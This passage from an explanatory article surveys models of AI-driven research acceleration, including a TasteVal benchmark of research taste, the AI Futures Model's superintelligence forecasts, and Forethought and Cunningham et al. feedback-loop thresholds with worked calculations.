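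Progress can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because companies keep buying chips and coding keeps getting cheaper. In 43% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, superintelligence arrives within three years of fully automated coding. The model defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

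The developers say these doublings come at a different pace than in *AI 2027* mainly because they now estimate that AI's taste improves more slowly. Nobody had yet tracked taste itself, so they based the new estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on various other measures.

### Putting TasteVal's trend into the model

Jaffe and Sherburn later plotted TasteVal's compute multipliers against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every 8 points.

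Replacing the value 8 with 4.6 in the AI Futures Model raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. It also moves the median arrival of superintelligence from 2030.5 to 2028.9 and raises the probability that it arrives before 2030 from 46% to 69%.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They assume that taste improves as fast per ECI point in frontier research as on their tasks, which run on one chip and have quick, reliable scores. They also assume that the recent trend will continue and that the parts of taste they didn't measure, including problem selection, will improve at the same rate.

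The assumption about problem selection is the hardest to defend, because the models that Hall and Myers tested improved much more at designing studies than at choosing questions. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the new figures are too high if problem selection improves more slowly than experimental taste.

The recent trend is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the doubling is 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, which includes the 8 points that Kokotajlo already assumed. Part of the acceleration may be an artifact of measuring taste by the computing time it saves.

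Jaffe and Sherburn put only the rate of improvement into the model, not the level. On their tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 already beats the best experts, yet AI companies still rely on people to set priorities. If the level doesn't carry over to frontier research, the rate may not either.

### Taste as extra researchers

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models the feedback loop without a separate equation for taste. It converts improvements in AI into an equivalent number of researchers working in parallel. For example, if a slightly better researcher speeds up a project as much as tripling the staff would, the improvement counts as tripling the staff.

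The AI Futures Model describes this unit as less natural than taste. Perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could replace one exceptional researcher, so the conversion becomes harder to interpret for large improvements. The conversion can still give sensible answers if each further improvement in quality helps about as much as the last.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, progress accelerates only if the parameter r is above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. It is lower if easy ideas run out quickly or if parallel researchers get in each other's way. Progress also slows as software approaches the limits of what a given amount of computing power can do.

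Daniel Eth and Davidson estimated the strength of this feedback in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another Forethought report. They compared the rate of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers and found that software was probably improving faster, which favors acceleration. People made most of the research decisions during the period they studied, so the finding applies to automated research only if AI researchers' judgment is good enough for them to count as additional people.

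### A loop that isn't strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their simplest calibrated model, this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point
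- the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

They put the first at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.154. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

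To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. The gain per point is then

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09.

They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain, and they consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high.

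But the average may understate the recent gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 0.17, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose".

The paper leaves modeling research taste to future work, but it describes how a lack of taste could stop an acceleration. Labor could remain a bottleneck if AI agents help with only some parts of research. AI might also improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on. If training requires two processes that use equal computing power and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency would only double even if AI cut that process's computing use to zero. AI that is good at tuning existing methods but bad at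 finding new ones could produce a short burst of progress like this.

Cunningham and colleagues also discuss a slower loop, from a 2026 paper by Davidson and other economists, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This could sustain an acceleration even if research taste improved slowly, provided the returns were large enough.

### Adding taste to the loop

Jaffe and Sherburn add TasteVal's trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model. A doubling every 4.6 points makes each unit of experimental computing power about 0.151 more productive per point, measured as a logarithm. Let e be the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI, and a the share that pays for running AI researchers. The loop sustains itself if

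0.151 × e + γ × a > 0.154,

where γ is the gain per point in how much work AI researchers do with a given amount of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3.

With a γ of 0.2, the left side is 0.176 in a fully automated lab that splits its spending equally between experiments and AI researchers, so the loop sustains itself. If people, experiments and AI researchers each receive a third of the spending, the left side is 0.117, which is below the threshold. Raising γ to 0.3 increases it to 0.150, which is still slightly too low.

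Taste alone isn't quite enough in this model, because the left side would be 0.151 even if a lab spent everything on experiments. In the AI Futures Model, the same rate of improvement produces a taste-only singularity in 88% of simulations. The two models therefore also differ in how much a given increase in research effort improves software.

The addition could count some improvement twice, because γ may already include better choices of experiments. The fully automated case also requires AI to choose the problems, which TasteVal doesn't test.

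These disagreements depend most on how much research taste improves with each gain in general capability. This parameter accounts for most of the change from *AI 2027* to the slower doublings in the newer model, and it is the only number that Jaffe and Sherburn changed to raise 51% to 88%. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, it is part of the gain in research effort per ECI point, which they consider the hardest quantity to measure. They propose a randomized trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. The trial would capture taste only if the models helped choose the projects and the trial ran long enough to show whether the choices were good.
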